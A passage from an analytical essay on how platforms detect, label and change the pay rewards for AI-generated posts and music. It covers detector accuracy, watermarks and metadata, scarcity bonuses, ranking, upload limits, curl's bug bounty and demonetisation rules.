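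Liu and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by cropping borders and changing playback speed to remove giveaways, and they tested only detectors with public code or checkpoints. Videos are far less compressed when their makers first upload them, which is a good argument for platforms to scan them then, but this advantage is lost if the maker has already posted the clip elsewhere. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports an odder failure on invented disaster footage. In 26 of 63 pairings of a detector with a source of fakes, the detector gave real videos the higher fake score more often than not. These results don't prove that TV is small for video, since a better detector may be possible, but platforms can use only the detectors that have been built.

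Music detectors also do very well on clean files, but *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (2026) reports that those trained for streaming do markedly worse on television audio, where music often plays beneath other sound. Detection is easier for a streaming service because it receives the track itself.

The French music service Deezer runs its own detector on every track it receives. In April 2026, Deezer reported about 75,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, or 44% of uploads (*AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) put the July count at nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These figures count any AI track the detector misses as human. The April figures leave about 95,000 other tracks a day, so a false positive rate of 1% would mislabel about 950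 human recordings a day as AI.

AI tracks draw 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, which judged 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025. At that rate, genuine listening to AI music comes to less than half a per cent of all streams. Deezer attributes the low share to its own measures, which include keeping the tracks out of its recommendations, so the audience might be larger on a service that promoted them.

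### Marks and labels

A watermark deliberately makes AI output different from human work, so that detectors need not guess. In the best-known scheme for text, a secret key and the preceding word determine how the vocabulary is split into "green" and "red" lists for each new word, and the model favours green words. Anyone with the key can count the green words in a text. If half the vocabulary is green, a person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones, give or take 7, while a watermarked text might contain 140. A person would reach 140 by chance less than once in ten million texts. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that their ceiling on detector performance hardly applies to a watermarked model, because the watermark pushes the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text towards 1.

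Rewriting wears away a watermark, however, and people can also forge one. By sending a watermarked model a million queries, Sadasivan and colleagues worked out approximate green lists for 181 common words, which let a person write text that the detector classified as the model's. Watermarks are therefore useful for identifying careless users of generators that add them, but they are poor evidence against someone whom an enemy might want to frame.

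Metadata is an even simpler method. The generator records in the file that AI made it, and the platform reads that record and shows a label. Indicator has tested this twice by posting AI images and videos made with mainstream tools. In October 2025, it published 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* covers the second audit, in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only one of the five that had not improved.

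The misses come largely from mismatched tag formats. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the press standards body IPTC, explains that OpenAI and Google write their tags in a format called C2PA, while Meta's generator uses IPTC's own format. LinkedIn seems to read only C2PA, so it caught everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Instagram seems to read only IPTC's tag. Pinterest reads both but couldn't parse Google's version of C2PA. LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%.

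Engineers could fix all of that, but they can't stop a poster who wants to deceive from choosing a tool that doesn't tag its output. Indicator's selection of files doesn't reflect this, because it used well-known tools that mostly tag their output. Even companies that do mark their output often give outsiders no good way to check. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 AI providers after new rules in California and the EU took effect in August 2026. Seven had no public detection tool, and among the others only one tool recognised every image from its own company's generator, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*.

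Disclosure by posters doesn't make up for what detectors miss. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results and 23% of that on Instagram, though the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts. On TikTok, posters' disclosures often appeared in a long string of hashtags, where few viewers would see them.

### What origin says about harm

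In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) offer a way to estimate how much misleading material a perfect AI detector would find. They gathered about 152,000 image and video posts on X that users had marked as misleading in Community Notes up to January 2026, and sorted them with keyword lists and a vision-language model that agreed with hand checks about nine times in ten.

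| | Image posts | Video posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real media with a false caption or context | 60% | 76% |
| Edited media | 23% | 9% |
| AI-generated media | 16% | 13% |

Even a perfect detector would miss most of these posts, because the footage is real and the caption is false. AI-made posts still spread unusually well. They were over-represented among the most popular 1% by a factor of about 1.6 for images and 1.25 for videos, making up roughly a quarter of viral images and a sixth of viral videos. Their number was rising fast when the data ended, so their share is probably higher now.

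The detector would also flag plenty of harmless posts, from openly labelled advertising to the video of the dancing father.

Whether AI made a post matters most when the post is presented as a record of a real event. If a photograph is supposed to prove that the parked vehicles are gone, learning that AI removed them is enough to reject it as proof. Learning that AI made a song on Deezer reveals much less about fraud, because the fraud there consists of fake streams, and fraudsters can fake streams of human recordings just as well.

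## Changing rewards without a detector

A platform can change the rewards for posting without knowing whether a post is harmful or AI-made. It can pay more for kinds of posts that are in short supply, rank by something other than clicks, pay only accounts with a large enough audience, or cap how often an account can post. These measures avoid a classifier's errors because they don't classify individual posts. They also affect harmless posters, so their usefulness depends on whether they affect bulk posters more than everyone else.

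### Paying more for what is scarce

Chaimanowong works out the pay version in the most detail. In the model, a handmade post costs c, a generated one is free, and either earns its creator (1 − γ)(p/q)^α, where p is the demand for that type of post, q is the supply and γ is the platform's share of revenue. The types are variations within one subject. For example, everyone wants a picture of a dog playing with a tennis ball, but viewers differ over the breed or the background. Creators who work by hand make their own favorite type, while those who use AI get whatever the tool produces.

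Take an invented case with two breeds. Half of the viewers and half of the creators prefer golden retrievers, and the other half prefer otterhounds, but the AI tool draws a retriever nine times in ten. Let α and γ both be 0.5. If everyone uses AI, the pay per picture is

- retrievers: 0.5 × (0.5/0.9)^0.5 = 0.37
- otterhounds: 0.5 × (0.5/0.1)^0.5 = 1.12

An AI user can't choose the breed, so they expect to earn 0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 1.12 ≈ 0.45. An otterhound enthusiast who draws one by hand earns 1.12 − c, which is more than 0.45 if c is below 0.67. Retriever enthusiasts never gain by working by hand, because a retriever picture earns less than 0.45 even before subtracting the cost.

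So the market corrects part of the shortage on its own. If handmade work costs 0.50, some otterhound enthusiasts start drawing and continue until an otterhound picture earns about 0.94, the point at which drawing and generating are equally profitable.

Chaimanowong proposes adding a flat bonus for any post whose ordinary earnings reach a set threshold. In this model, posts earn a lot only when demand exceeds supply, so the platform can identify undersupplied types of post from its payment records, without estimating demand or knowing how anyone made a post. The platform has no reason to pay a larger bonus to creators whose posts already earn more, because they need less extra money to choose handmade work.

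In the table, the last column adds a bonus of 0.39 for every picture that earns at least 0.60.

| | Everyone uses AI | Handmade work costs 0.50, no bonus | Handmade work costs 0.50, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otterhounds as a share of pictures | 10% | 14% | 35% |
| Creators working by hand | 0% | 5% | 27% |
| Pay for a retriever | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Pay for an otterhound, before bonus | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
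| Platform's revenue per viewer | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Cost of the bonus per viewer | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Platform's profit per viewer | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The bonus brings supply much closer to demand, but the platform loses money on it. About a fifth of the bonus also goes to AI users who happened to get an otterhound.

Chaimanowong reports better results for the platform. In a simulation with a poorly trained AI model, a bonus raised profit by 3%. A second simulation ran for ten rounds, and in each one the AI model trained on the previous round's posts. Without a bonus, the model's output drifted towards a middle type that few viewers wanted. By the last round, the platform was earning 14% more with the best bonus scheme than with no bonus.

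But the platform in those simulations keeps 90% of revenue, while Chaimanowong says companies like Meta and YouTube usually keep 30% to 45%. In the dog example, if handmade work always costs as much as the creators' cut of one like, as Chaimanowong assumes, a small bonus pays for itself only when the platform keeps more than about 64%. A platform that already gives creators most of the money gains less from each extra like and has to pay a larger bonus to change what creators choose. Chaimanowong proves that no other pay scheme would earn the platform more, but the proof requires γ to be at most 2α/(1 + α). That limit is 0.67 when α is 0.5, so the proof doesn't cover the simulated platforms.

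Other results in the paper show further limits to the bonus. No bonus, however large, removes all AI posts. If the bonus is too large, there is no stable outcome, because creators move into a neglected type until its earnings fall below the threshold, then leave when the bonus disappears. The bonus also becomes less useful as AI improves. With a platform share of 85%, a bonus raised profit when the AI tool's output was split 90/10 or 85/15 between two equally popular types. At 80/20, the platform did best by paying no bonus and letting everyone use AI.

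Two assumptions matter even more for harmful posts. The first is that AI users can't steer the tool towards whatever is scarce. Chaimanowong argues that a detailed enough prompt takes effort, which is fair for fine points of style, but typing "otterhound" takes almost none, so anyone can collect a bonus meant for people who draw. The second is that each creator makes at most one post. A person who can upload a thousand AI pictures will get about a hundred otterhounds by luck, and the extra supply will push pay down for everyone. The scheme therefore relies on an upload limit, which the model assumes.

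The main objection to the bonus is that a scarce type of post may be harmful. Chaimanowong's model has a term for likes but none for harm or quality, and the paper aims to preserve human-made work rather than reduce harm. In the hour after an explosion, thousands of people want footage and almost nobody has any, so a fabricated clip would earn more than nearly anything else on the platform and would also qualify for the bonus. If the neglected type in the table were invented atrocities instead of otterhounds, the bonus would raise their share of posts from 14% to 35%.

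Removing harmful posts helps less under such a formula because the remaining ones become scarcer and so earn more. If a platform removes half of the posts of one type before they earn anything, each remaining post earns 41% more when α is 0.5, so the average poster's income falls by 29% instead of 50%. A scarcity bonus therefore needs a rule about which subjects qualify, and applying that rule means judging posts.

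### Ranking on something other than engagement

Ranking decides how many views a post gets, so it affects people who post for attention as well as those who post for money. Most ranking systems favour engagement, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators respond. Creators in the model can improve quality, which users like but which takes more effort, or use tricks such as clickbait, which take less effort but which users dislike. Both raise engagement. The platform shows each user the most engaging post they would still accept, and a creator gains only if the platform shows their post.

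A simplified version with invented numbers gives the main results. Suppose a post is worth 1 + quality − tricks to a user, who accepts any post worth at least 0, and engagement is quality + tricks. A creator gains 1 from being shown and loses 1 for each unit of quality.

If a platform ranks posts by engagement and tricks take no effort, every creator adds them until the post is barely acceptable, so users get a value of 0. If the platform picked posts at random, creators would add neither quality nor tricks, and users would get 1. If it ranked on quality alone, creators would compete on quality and users would get more than 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove the same ordering for some versions of their full model, in which engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. Engagement ranking can also produce less engagement than ranking on quality, because creators change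 what they make.

Raising the cost of clickbait while still ranking on engagement may make posts worse. In the simplified version, a creator who raises quality can also use more tricks, because users tolerate more of them in a better post. When tricks are free, a creator will spend up to 1 on quality, but when each unit of tricks costs 0.2, the creator will spend at most 0.67. Immorlica and colleagues find that average quality can also fall in this way in the full model, and that higher-quality posts in Twitter data tend to contain more tricks.

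Facebook has tried changing how its ranking system weights reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported from internal documents that the system began in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight in steps and set it to zero for anger in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

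The change required a judgement about one kind of click, not about any post. It must also have reduced the reach of accurate reports about things that deserve anger, such as a local hospital's unsafe wards. The finding concerns what users saw, and a new ranking formula alters feeds at once even if everybody keeps posting the same things, so lower exposure doesn't prove that posters were making less of this material. The evidence on that point is still the complaints from publishers and politicians that Iyer recounts.

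In the design code he described to Hendrix, Iyer asks platforms to go further by optimising for quality, particularly in important conversations, and by letting users say what they don't want to see, even if they click on it. He said every such effort he had seen had produced a positive outcome, though he gave no measurements. He also acknowledged that there is no established way to measure what users think of quality.

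Rewarding quality can still require a classifier, because the platform has to estimate quality. Immorlica and colleagues call ranking on quality an idealised benchmark because a platform often can't work out quality from the data it has. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, study creators whose AI tools learn from one another's work. They find that two common ways of sharing out attention, giving it all to the best post or dividing it in proportion to quality, can leave creators with no stable choice of effort. Their alternative gives each creator a fixed share multiplied by the quality of that creator's own work, so rewards don't depend on how well rivals do. But the platform has to know that quality, which could be a measure such as the predicted chance that a user will be satisfied.

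A model that predicts satisfaction for each post is effectively a classifier. Its mistakes probably harm posters less than a moderation classifier's, because a low score reduces the post's audience but doesn't delete the post. Setting the weight on angry reactions to zero requires no prediction, so it is the better example of a measure that works without a detector.

### Rewards for accurate sharing

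People also post and share for approval. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of Misinformation Is Habitual, Not Just Lazy or Biased*, ran a series of online studies with 2,476 participants. The 15% who shared news most habitually accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news that participants shared. Ceylan and colleagues suggest that likes and comments train people to share whatever gets a response, until they do it without thinking about whether it is true. In another part of the research, participants who were rewarded for sharing accurately kept sharing more accurately after the rewards stopped.

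In *Changing the Incentive Structure of Social Media Platforms to Halt the Spread of Misinformation*, Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023) ran six experiments with 951 people. They tied social rewards and punishments to whether a post was true by adding "trust" and "distrust" buttons to the usual likes and dislikes. Participants then shared a larger proportion of the true posts relative to the false ones, and their engagement didn't drop. The buttons seem to work because people can like a joke they don't believe, but are less likely to say they trust it.

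In both sets of experiments, the researchers chose the posts and already knew which were accurate. On a real platform, users would have to judge which posts are true. Supporters of a politician could agree to press "distrust" on every critical report, and a bulk poster could buy trust from the same vendors who sell accounts for a few cents. The participants were ordinary people with no financial stake, so the results are weak evidence of how someone who runs forty accounts for a living would respond. Trust and distrust buttons may be most useful against the resharing that gives a bulk poster an audience. In the expected-gain formula, less resharing would lower the views, v, but not the pay per view.

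Money may not improve accuracy either: on Weibo, pay brought in more corrections but not better ones.

### Minimum audiences

A payout minimum withholds money until an account or a post reaches a certain audience size. YouTube raised its minimum in January 2018 to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 watch hours in the past year, and said that 99% of affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year. Spotify announced in November 2023 that songs with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year would stop earning royalties. Spotify said these songs had been earning about three cents a month on average.

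These figures show how little the affected accounts lost, but not whether bulk uploads fell. They do suggest that most genuine hobbyists lost only small sums, while a person with thousands of uploads lost an income made up of such sums. A minimum per song also affects bulk posters in a way that a minimum per account doesn't, because they can't reach it by combining the audiences of many unpopular songs.

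Anyone who controls the audience has an obvious way around Spotify's minimum-stream rule. A fraudster with 10,000 songs and enough bots to stream each one 900 times would earn nothing under the rule. If the same bots played only 900 of the songs, each would get 10,000 streams and qualify. The fraudster would then upload fewer songs, which is some gain, but the platform would pay out as much as it did before the rule.

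Chaimanowong's earnings threshold similarly guards against paying for flops and spam. In a real feed, it would also favour whatever attracts a crowd quickly. A false war video can pass 100,000 views in an afternoon, a number that a careful local reporter may never reach. Minimum audience requirements are therefore better at excluding the mass of unsuccessful slop than the few harmful posts that spread.

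### Limits on uploading and forwarding

An upload limit targets the main advantage AI gives bulk posters. In September 2023, after AI-written books began to appear in large numbers, The Guardian reported that Amazon had capped its self-publishing service at three new titles a day. The cap inconveniences almost nobody who writes their own books, since no human author needs to publish more than a thousand titles a year. It is also far too loose to stop someone who publishes one AI-written book a day. A cap on social media would have to be closer to the rate at which honest users post, because a newsroom covering an election may legitimately post every few minutes.

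A daily cap on videos is easy to get around by opening more accounts, but it works better if each account also needs a minimum audience. An account that posts 50 videos a day could meet TikTok's requirement of 100,000 views in 30 days with an average of 67 views per video. Under a hypothetical cap of five videos a day, it would need an average of 667. Splitting the videos across ten accounts doesn't help, because each account has to qualify separately. Posters therefore can't make up for low views per video by cheaply producing more videos.

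Iyer's code includes limits on individual accounts for a different reason, to keep small groups from dominating what everyone else reads. The limits apply to posters who want influence as well as those who want money. Because posts are rationed, a well-funded campaign can't simply pay to post more from each account, although it can still recruit more people.

WhatsApp provides the clearest measured effect of a limit on forwarding. Its messages are encrypted, so the company can't run a classifier on their contents, but the app can count how many times a message has been forwarded. In April 2020 WhatsApp began letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time once it had been forwarded five or more times. Within weeks it reported a 70% fall in the number of these highly forwarded messages.

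The count includes prayers, recipes and accurate health advice as well as rumours, and WhatsApp couldn't say whether the mix had changed. Any claim that it improved rests on the assumption that false messages rely more on long chains of forwarding than true ones do. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo et al., 2019) simulated the effect of an earlier, looser limit using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and concluded that such limits delay the spread of a message but can't stop one that is viral enough. A delay still helps when fact-checkers are working, or when a rumour matters only until polls close.

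### When curl stopped paying for bug reports

All these measures leave some reward in place, but the software project curl removed the money altogether. Curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2019 it began offering a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws in it. *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, a blog post by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), explains the decision to stop and reports that the bounty had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or over $1,150 each.

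The bounty went only to reports that the curl team had confirmed, but submitting unlikely ones could still be worthwhile. If a reporter with an AI model had one chance in a hundred of being right, a report would be worth about $11.50 on average for a few minutes' work, and volunteers would have to check the wrong ones. In *Death by a thousand slops*, from July 2025, Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and that about 5% had turned out to be genuine, down from more than 15% in earlier years. He described the checking as a serious mental toll. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, which he described as an attempt to "remove the incentives for submitting made up lies".

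Curl also moved its reports from HackerOne, a bug bounty service, to the code-hosting site GitHub at the same time, so nobody could be sure why reports fell. Stenberg wrote in an email on 12 February 2026 that the number had gone down but slop was still arriving. Two weeks later, in *curl security moves again*, he wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially" and wondered whether the people sending slop just hadn't found the new address. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

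What happened next is hard to fit into a simple story about money.

| Period | Bounty | Reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Fewer than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double the earlier rate | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Sharp fall | No figure |
| April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Stenberg (2026) reported the April figures in *High-Quality Chaos* and said that slop was no longer a problem. A later post dated the change to spring 2026 and called the slop reports "practically gone". By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

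If the volume doubled and the confirmed share at least tripled, the project was getting at least six times as many genuine reports as in 2025, without paying for any of them. It was also getting nearly 80% more reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Some of these described ordinary bugs and weren't slop, but they all needed checking. Removing the reward therefore improved the average report without reducing the work of checking them.

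Improved AI tools explain much of the change better than the end of the bounty does, although the timing is close. In his weekly email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg attributed the flood of good reports mainly to AI-powered tools and said many other open-source projects were seeing the same thing. HackerOne's figures for 2025, before the bounty ended, showed curl's reports rising sharply while those of Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed flat or fell slightly. If those three projects escaped the slop, bounties alone can't have been enough to attract it. Stenberg still suspected that the money was a large part of the explanation, but he didn't know why curl was hit hardest.

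People also report flaws for reasons other than bounties. A reporter gets public credit, and an AI company gets to demonstrate its tools. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how, in November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, at the project's request. No bounty rule would have affected that. Similarly, some people on social networks post to gain followers or to help one side in a war, and they go on posting after the pay stops.

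### Who lost out in good faith

Ending the bounty, like any flat cut in pay, fell hardest on people who do careful work. A researcher who spends a week finding a real flaw lost at least $1,150 on average, while someone submitting generated reports lost only a small chance of a payout. Stenberg expected the best reporters to keep telling the project what they found. The rise in confirmed flaws is consistent with that, but new reporters with AI tools could have more than replaced experienced ones who left. Curl has not published a count of who stopped reporting, and there is no record of the flaws that nobody looked for.

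He had also considered charging a small fee for each report, which would have raised the cost of posting instead of cutting the reward. He rejected the idea because taking payments from many countries and handling refunds and disputed charges would burden a small project, and because a fee would put off some people with genuine findings. A platform with millions of users could administer the same fee more easily, but it would exclude the poorest posters first.

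Curl found it easier to control contributions of code. Stenberg notes that about 200 automatic tests run on each proposed change, and nobody on the team needs to look at it until it passes. The contributor has to deal with any failures, whether a person or an AI model wrote the code. Some other projects take a similar approach. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, examined the published rules of 67 prominent open-source projects and found three approaches: prohibiting AI contributions, allowing them if contributors disclose AI use and take responsibility for the work, and holding every contribution to the existing quality standard without special rules for AI. The last approach needs no AI-origin detector, but it does need a standard that is easy to check. Software projects can use automatic tests for this, but a video of a bridge collapse comes with no comparable test of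 whether the bridge fell.

By autumn 2026 curl's maintainers were receiving more good reports than they could handle. From 26 October the project asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them, and to keep only the serious ones private. Stenberg acknowledged that this is worse for existing curl users because it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws.

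## Withholding pay from content a detector flags

Curl stopped paying anyone, but a platform whose creators live on its payments can't easily do that, so YouTube, X and several music services withhold money only from certain posts or accounts. Most of their methods for identifying these involve some kind of detector.

| Platform | What the rule covers | How the platform finds it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
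| YouTube, from July 2025 | Mass-produced or repetitive videos | Automated checks on channels | No pay |
| YouTube, December 2026 | Fully AI-made music | Tools that flag AI tracks | No share of subscription money |
| X, March 2026 | AI-made war videos without a label | Community Notes, metadata and other signals | 90 days without revenue sharing, then permanent exclusion |
| X, April 2026 | Bulk aggregation and clickbait | Posting habits | Lower payouts |
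| Deezer | Fully AI-made tracks | Its own detector, run on every upload | A label and no recommendations |
| Tidal, November 2026 | AI-made tracks | Detection across its catalogue | Deletion |

### YouTube's rules on repetitive videos

YouTube began enforcing its current rules on 15 July 2025. The rules ended pay for mass-produced, repetitive or misleading videos, including those with misleading thumbnails, according to Verdict (2026). A year later the company renamed the policy "Generic or Repetitive Content" and listed three kinds of video that can't earn money, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026). A spokesperson said the rules themselves had not changed.

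Generic videos look as if they came from a template, or feel repetitive when watched several in a row from the same channel. "Unsatisfying or off-putting" videos rely on shock or emotional manipulation. YouTube's examples include a series about animals in exaggerated peril and realistic footage of a natural disaster that never happened. The invented bridge collapse would lose its pay under this category. The last category covers AI-made "experts" who give advice on health, law, money or politics. Using AI does not by itself put a video in any of these categories, so an AI-origin detector can supply evidence but can't settle a case.

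Some of YouTube's pay rules are much easier to apply than others. According to its policy update log, in February 2026 YouTube let videos showing 30-round gun magazines earn advertising money, raising the previous limit of 29 rounds. Reviewers will agree on how to apply that limit because it is a number. In March YouTube withdrew advertising from shocking videos whose subjects "appear to be young, whether human or non-human", and reviewers could easily disagree about the age of a cartoon animal.

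### Three ways to treat AI-made music

In early December 2026, YouTube said it would "exclude tracks that are fully AI from subscription payouts" (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). According to *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026), the tracks could still earn advertising money, but only if they count as "original" under the existing rules. YouTube wants subscription money to go to human artists. If AI tracks drew 1% to 3% of plays, as they do on Deezer, and the subscription pool stayed the same size, excluding them would raise everyone else's subscription payouts by about 1% to 3%.

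The word "fully" excludes tracks made partly with AI, such as one where a person sings over a generated backing track, and Hutchinson expects questions about where YouTube will draw the line. Posters therefore have a reason to add a little human work, and the detector has to judge how much AI was used, which is harder than telling wholly generated tracks from wholly human ones.

Deezer takes a milder approach, labeling the AI tracks it detects and keeping them out of its recommendations, which reduces their plays and so their income. It says it also excludes streams it judges fraudulent from royalty payments. This second measure is broader, since it depends on detecting fake listeners and applies equally to human recordings streamed by bots.

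Tidal has gone furthest. Kotzer reports that it announced a complete ban on AI-made tracks about a week before YouTube's decision, and Kotaku's headline put the number of songs to be deleted at 29 million. Deleting that many songs requires automated detection, because nobody can listen to them all. Even if 99% of the flagged tracks were AI-made, Tidal would delete 290,000 human recordings.

The effects of bans and payout rules are rarely measured. The closest evidence is a pair of natural experiments on Chinese art platforms in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it prohibited AI-made artwork. This is some evidence that human artists respond to how a platform treats AI work. It doesn't show how much AI art got past the ban, and the artists may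 have been responding to the stance the ban signalled rather than to its enforcement.

### X and the war videos

A rule X announced in March 2026 applies only to AI-made videos of armed conflict posted without disclosing the use of AI. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that a first violation would suspend the poster from revenue sharing for 90 days and a further violation would exclude them permanently. X would identify violations through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals left by AI tools, 404 Media reported. The rule does not remove the video or the account.

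In theory, the sanction looks strong for an account with average earnings. X's payouts in the first seven months of revenue sharing averaged about $300 per creator, so losing 90 days of payouts would cost about $130. The ten-cent post from the earlier example earns $10 if nobody catches it. If a caught post earns nothing, the poster loses money when X catches more than 7% of such posts. In October 2023, Community Notes appeared on 32% of the popular false posts that NewsGuard checked, which would be more than enough.

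Losing future pay deters people less when a single post could earn a lot. If one fake missile strike would earn $500, the break-even rate rises to 79%, because the poster risks only $130 of future pay to earn it. Accounts with high regular earnings have more to lose. The Global Disinformation Index estimated that harmful German-language accounts on X made thousands of euros a week, and 90 days at €2,000 a week comes to more than €25,000. But whoever ran the 31 hacked accounts in Pakistan risked the owners' future earnings, not their own.

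The rule also covers only a small part of the problem, because most of the misleading videos that Chrysidis and colleagues tallied on X were real footage with a false caption or context. A poster who presents footage of an old air strike as new still gets paid under the March rule, unless a Community Note on the post cancels its earnings, as does a poster who adds an AI label that few viewers will notice. Posters who use AI can also remove the marks that X looks for, which 404 Media calls trivially easy.

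In April 2026 X cut payouts for high-volume aggregators to 60% and planned a further 20% drop in the next payment cycle, according to Verdict. It also reduced payments to accounts that put "BREAKING" in nearly every post, and to those that rely on reposts and clickbait. X can find some of this behavior by counting, which avoids most of the difficulty of judging content. This is still a crude form of detection, and an account can evade part of it by no longer using the word "BREAKING".

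The cut alone is too small to deter cheap posting. An aggregator who spends ten cents on a post that earns $10 makes a profit of $9.90. If X pays only 60% of the $10, the profit falls to $5.90. The second cut, of 20%, lowers it to $4.70 if it applies to the reduced payout, or $3.90 if it applies to the original one. A small newsroom that spends $8 on a post earning the same $10 would go from a $2 profit to a $2 loss at the 60% rate if X wrongly classed it as an aggregator.

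### Looking for producers, not posts

A platform that pays accounts can also look for suspicious ones. In July 2026, Jim Louderback's newsletter on online creators described a Google research paper on removing whole groups of linked channels from "a major Online Video Platform". The system looks at when and how fast channels upload, which accounts are connected, whether they share infrastructure and scripts, and how similar their titles and descriptions are. In six months it terminated 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters. In *The Slop Purge Has Arrived*, Louderback infers that the platform is YouTube, because the paper's authors work at Google and the signals fit.

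Removing linked accounts goes beyond withholding pay, but it can raise a poster's losses in a way that a payout rule alone can't. In the earlier example, a ten-cent poster who lost one account could rebuild it for $5.30, so deterrence required catching 74% of posts. If one detection takes down forty linked accounts, rebuilding costs $212 and the required rate falls to 4.5%. The average cluster in the paper had only 2.6 channels, and for three or fewer channels the required rate is still above 40%.

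Because the average is small, legitimate groups of channels might be caught by mistake. Two or three channels that share a template and an upload schedule could be mass-producing slop, or they could be a cookery show, its Spanish edition and a channel for clips. Louderback thinks podcast networks, children's media companies and translation businesses are most exposed. Google reports that it overturned fewer than 1% of the 130,000 terminations, which is fewer than 1,300 channels and counts only those whose owners appealed and won. If 30% of wronged owners did so, up to about 4,300 channels would have been removed by mistake.

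### Creators who lost pay by mistake

YouTube's pay rules have hurt the wrong people before. Wilder Davies (2017) reported in *YouTube Advertising Crackdown Puts Some Creators Out of Work* that some creators lost as much as 80% of their monthly sales when YouTube tried to remove advertising from offensive videos in 2017. Some of them stopped posting or moved to rival sites.

In 2026 the complaints came from "faceless" creators, who narrate over footage or animation without appearing on camera. The clean-up began in January with the 16 large channels mentioned earlier, which had 35 million subscribers in total. Digiday's *The state of generative AI in the creator economy* (2026) cites a count by the video-editing company Kapwing that placed them among the 100 most-subscribed slop channels. By June, Constantin reports, faceless creators whose videos were entirely human-made were saying that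 the crackdown penalised them too, because YouTube's algorithm now favoured hosts who show their faces.

A rule that penalised faceless channels could be wrong more often than right, even though many faceless creators do use AI tools to mass-produce videos, as Digiday noted in an earlier article on the rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 channels are mass-produced, that 8 of those 10 are faceless, and that 9 of the other 90 are faceless too. The rule would then penalise 9 honest channels and 8 mass-produced ones.

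Losing pay from YouTube also hurts these creators more than others. Most of what marketers spend on sponsored YouTube videos goes to creators who show their faces and personalities, according to Digiday, so a faceless channel has fewer sponsors to fall back on.

Creators can contest a decision by YouTube to suspend their channel's payments. If the algorithm recommends the channel less often, its income falls, but there is no decision to contest. YouTube is also testing a survey in which viewers rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin reports doubts about its accuracy, which seem reasonable given how badly the volunteers in the video study by Liu and colleagues did at spotting fakes. Creators can't easily appeal a low score from viewers, either.

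Withholding pay can be wrong even when the detector is right. YouTube stopped paying a patient with ALS, a disease that can take away speech, who has a Neuralink brain implant and speaks with an AI voice. It later apologised and restored the payments. Kotzer cites the case as a failure of automated detection, but an accurate detector of AI-generated content would also have flagged the voice.

No platform publishes its rate of wrongful demonetisation, but Facebook's EU appeal figures for the first half of 2025 give a lower bound for one company. Owners got 2.1% of all its earnings restrictions lifted on appeal, compared with less than 1% of Google's terminations. Neither figure includes mistakes that creators didn't appeal.

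### Making creators declare AI use

A platform can rely less on its detector if it makes creators declare their use of AI and punishes those it catches hiding it. Juan Wu, Zhe Zhang and Amit Mehra model this rule in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*. Each creator makes one post. A handmade post costs c and has quality 1. An AI-made post costs a smaller amount, g, and has quality v, which may be above or below 1. The platform keeps a share γ of the revenue.

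Viewers mark down posts that carry an AI label and value them at only a·v. The factor a differs between creators and is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a war reporter might have an a near 0 and a maker of abstract wallpaper an a near 1. The detector catches AI use with probability β. A creator whom the platform catches hiding it pays a penalty F, and viewers mark the post down by a further factor k for the dishonesty. The creator chooses between three payoffs:

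- by hand: (1 − γ) − c
- AI, declared: (1 − γ)·a·v − g
- AI, hidden: (1 − γ)·[β(a·k·v − F) + (1 − β)·v] − g

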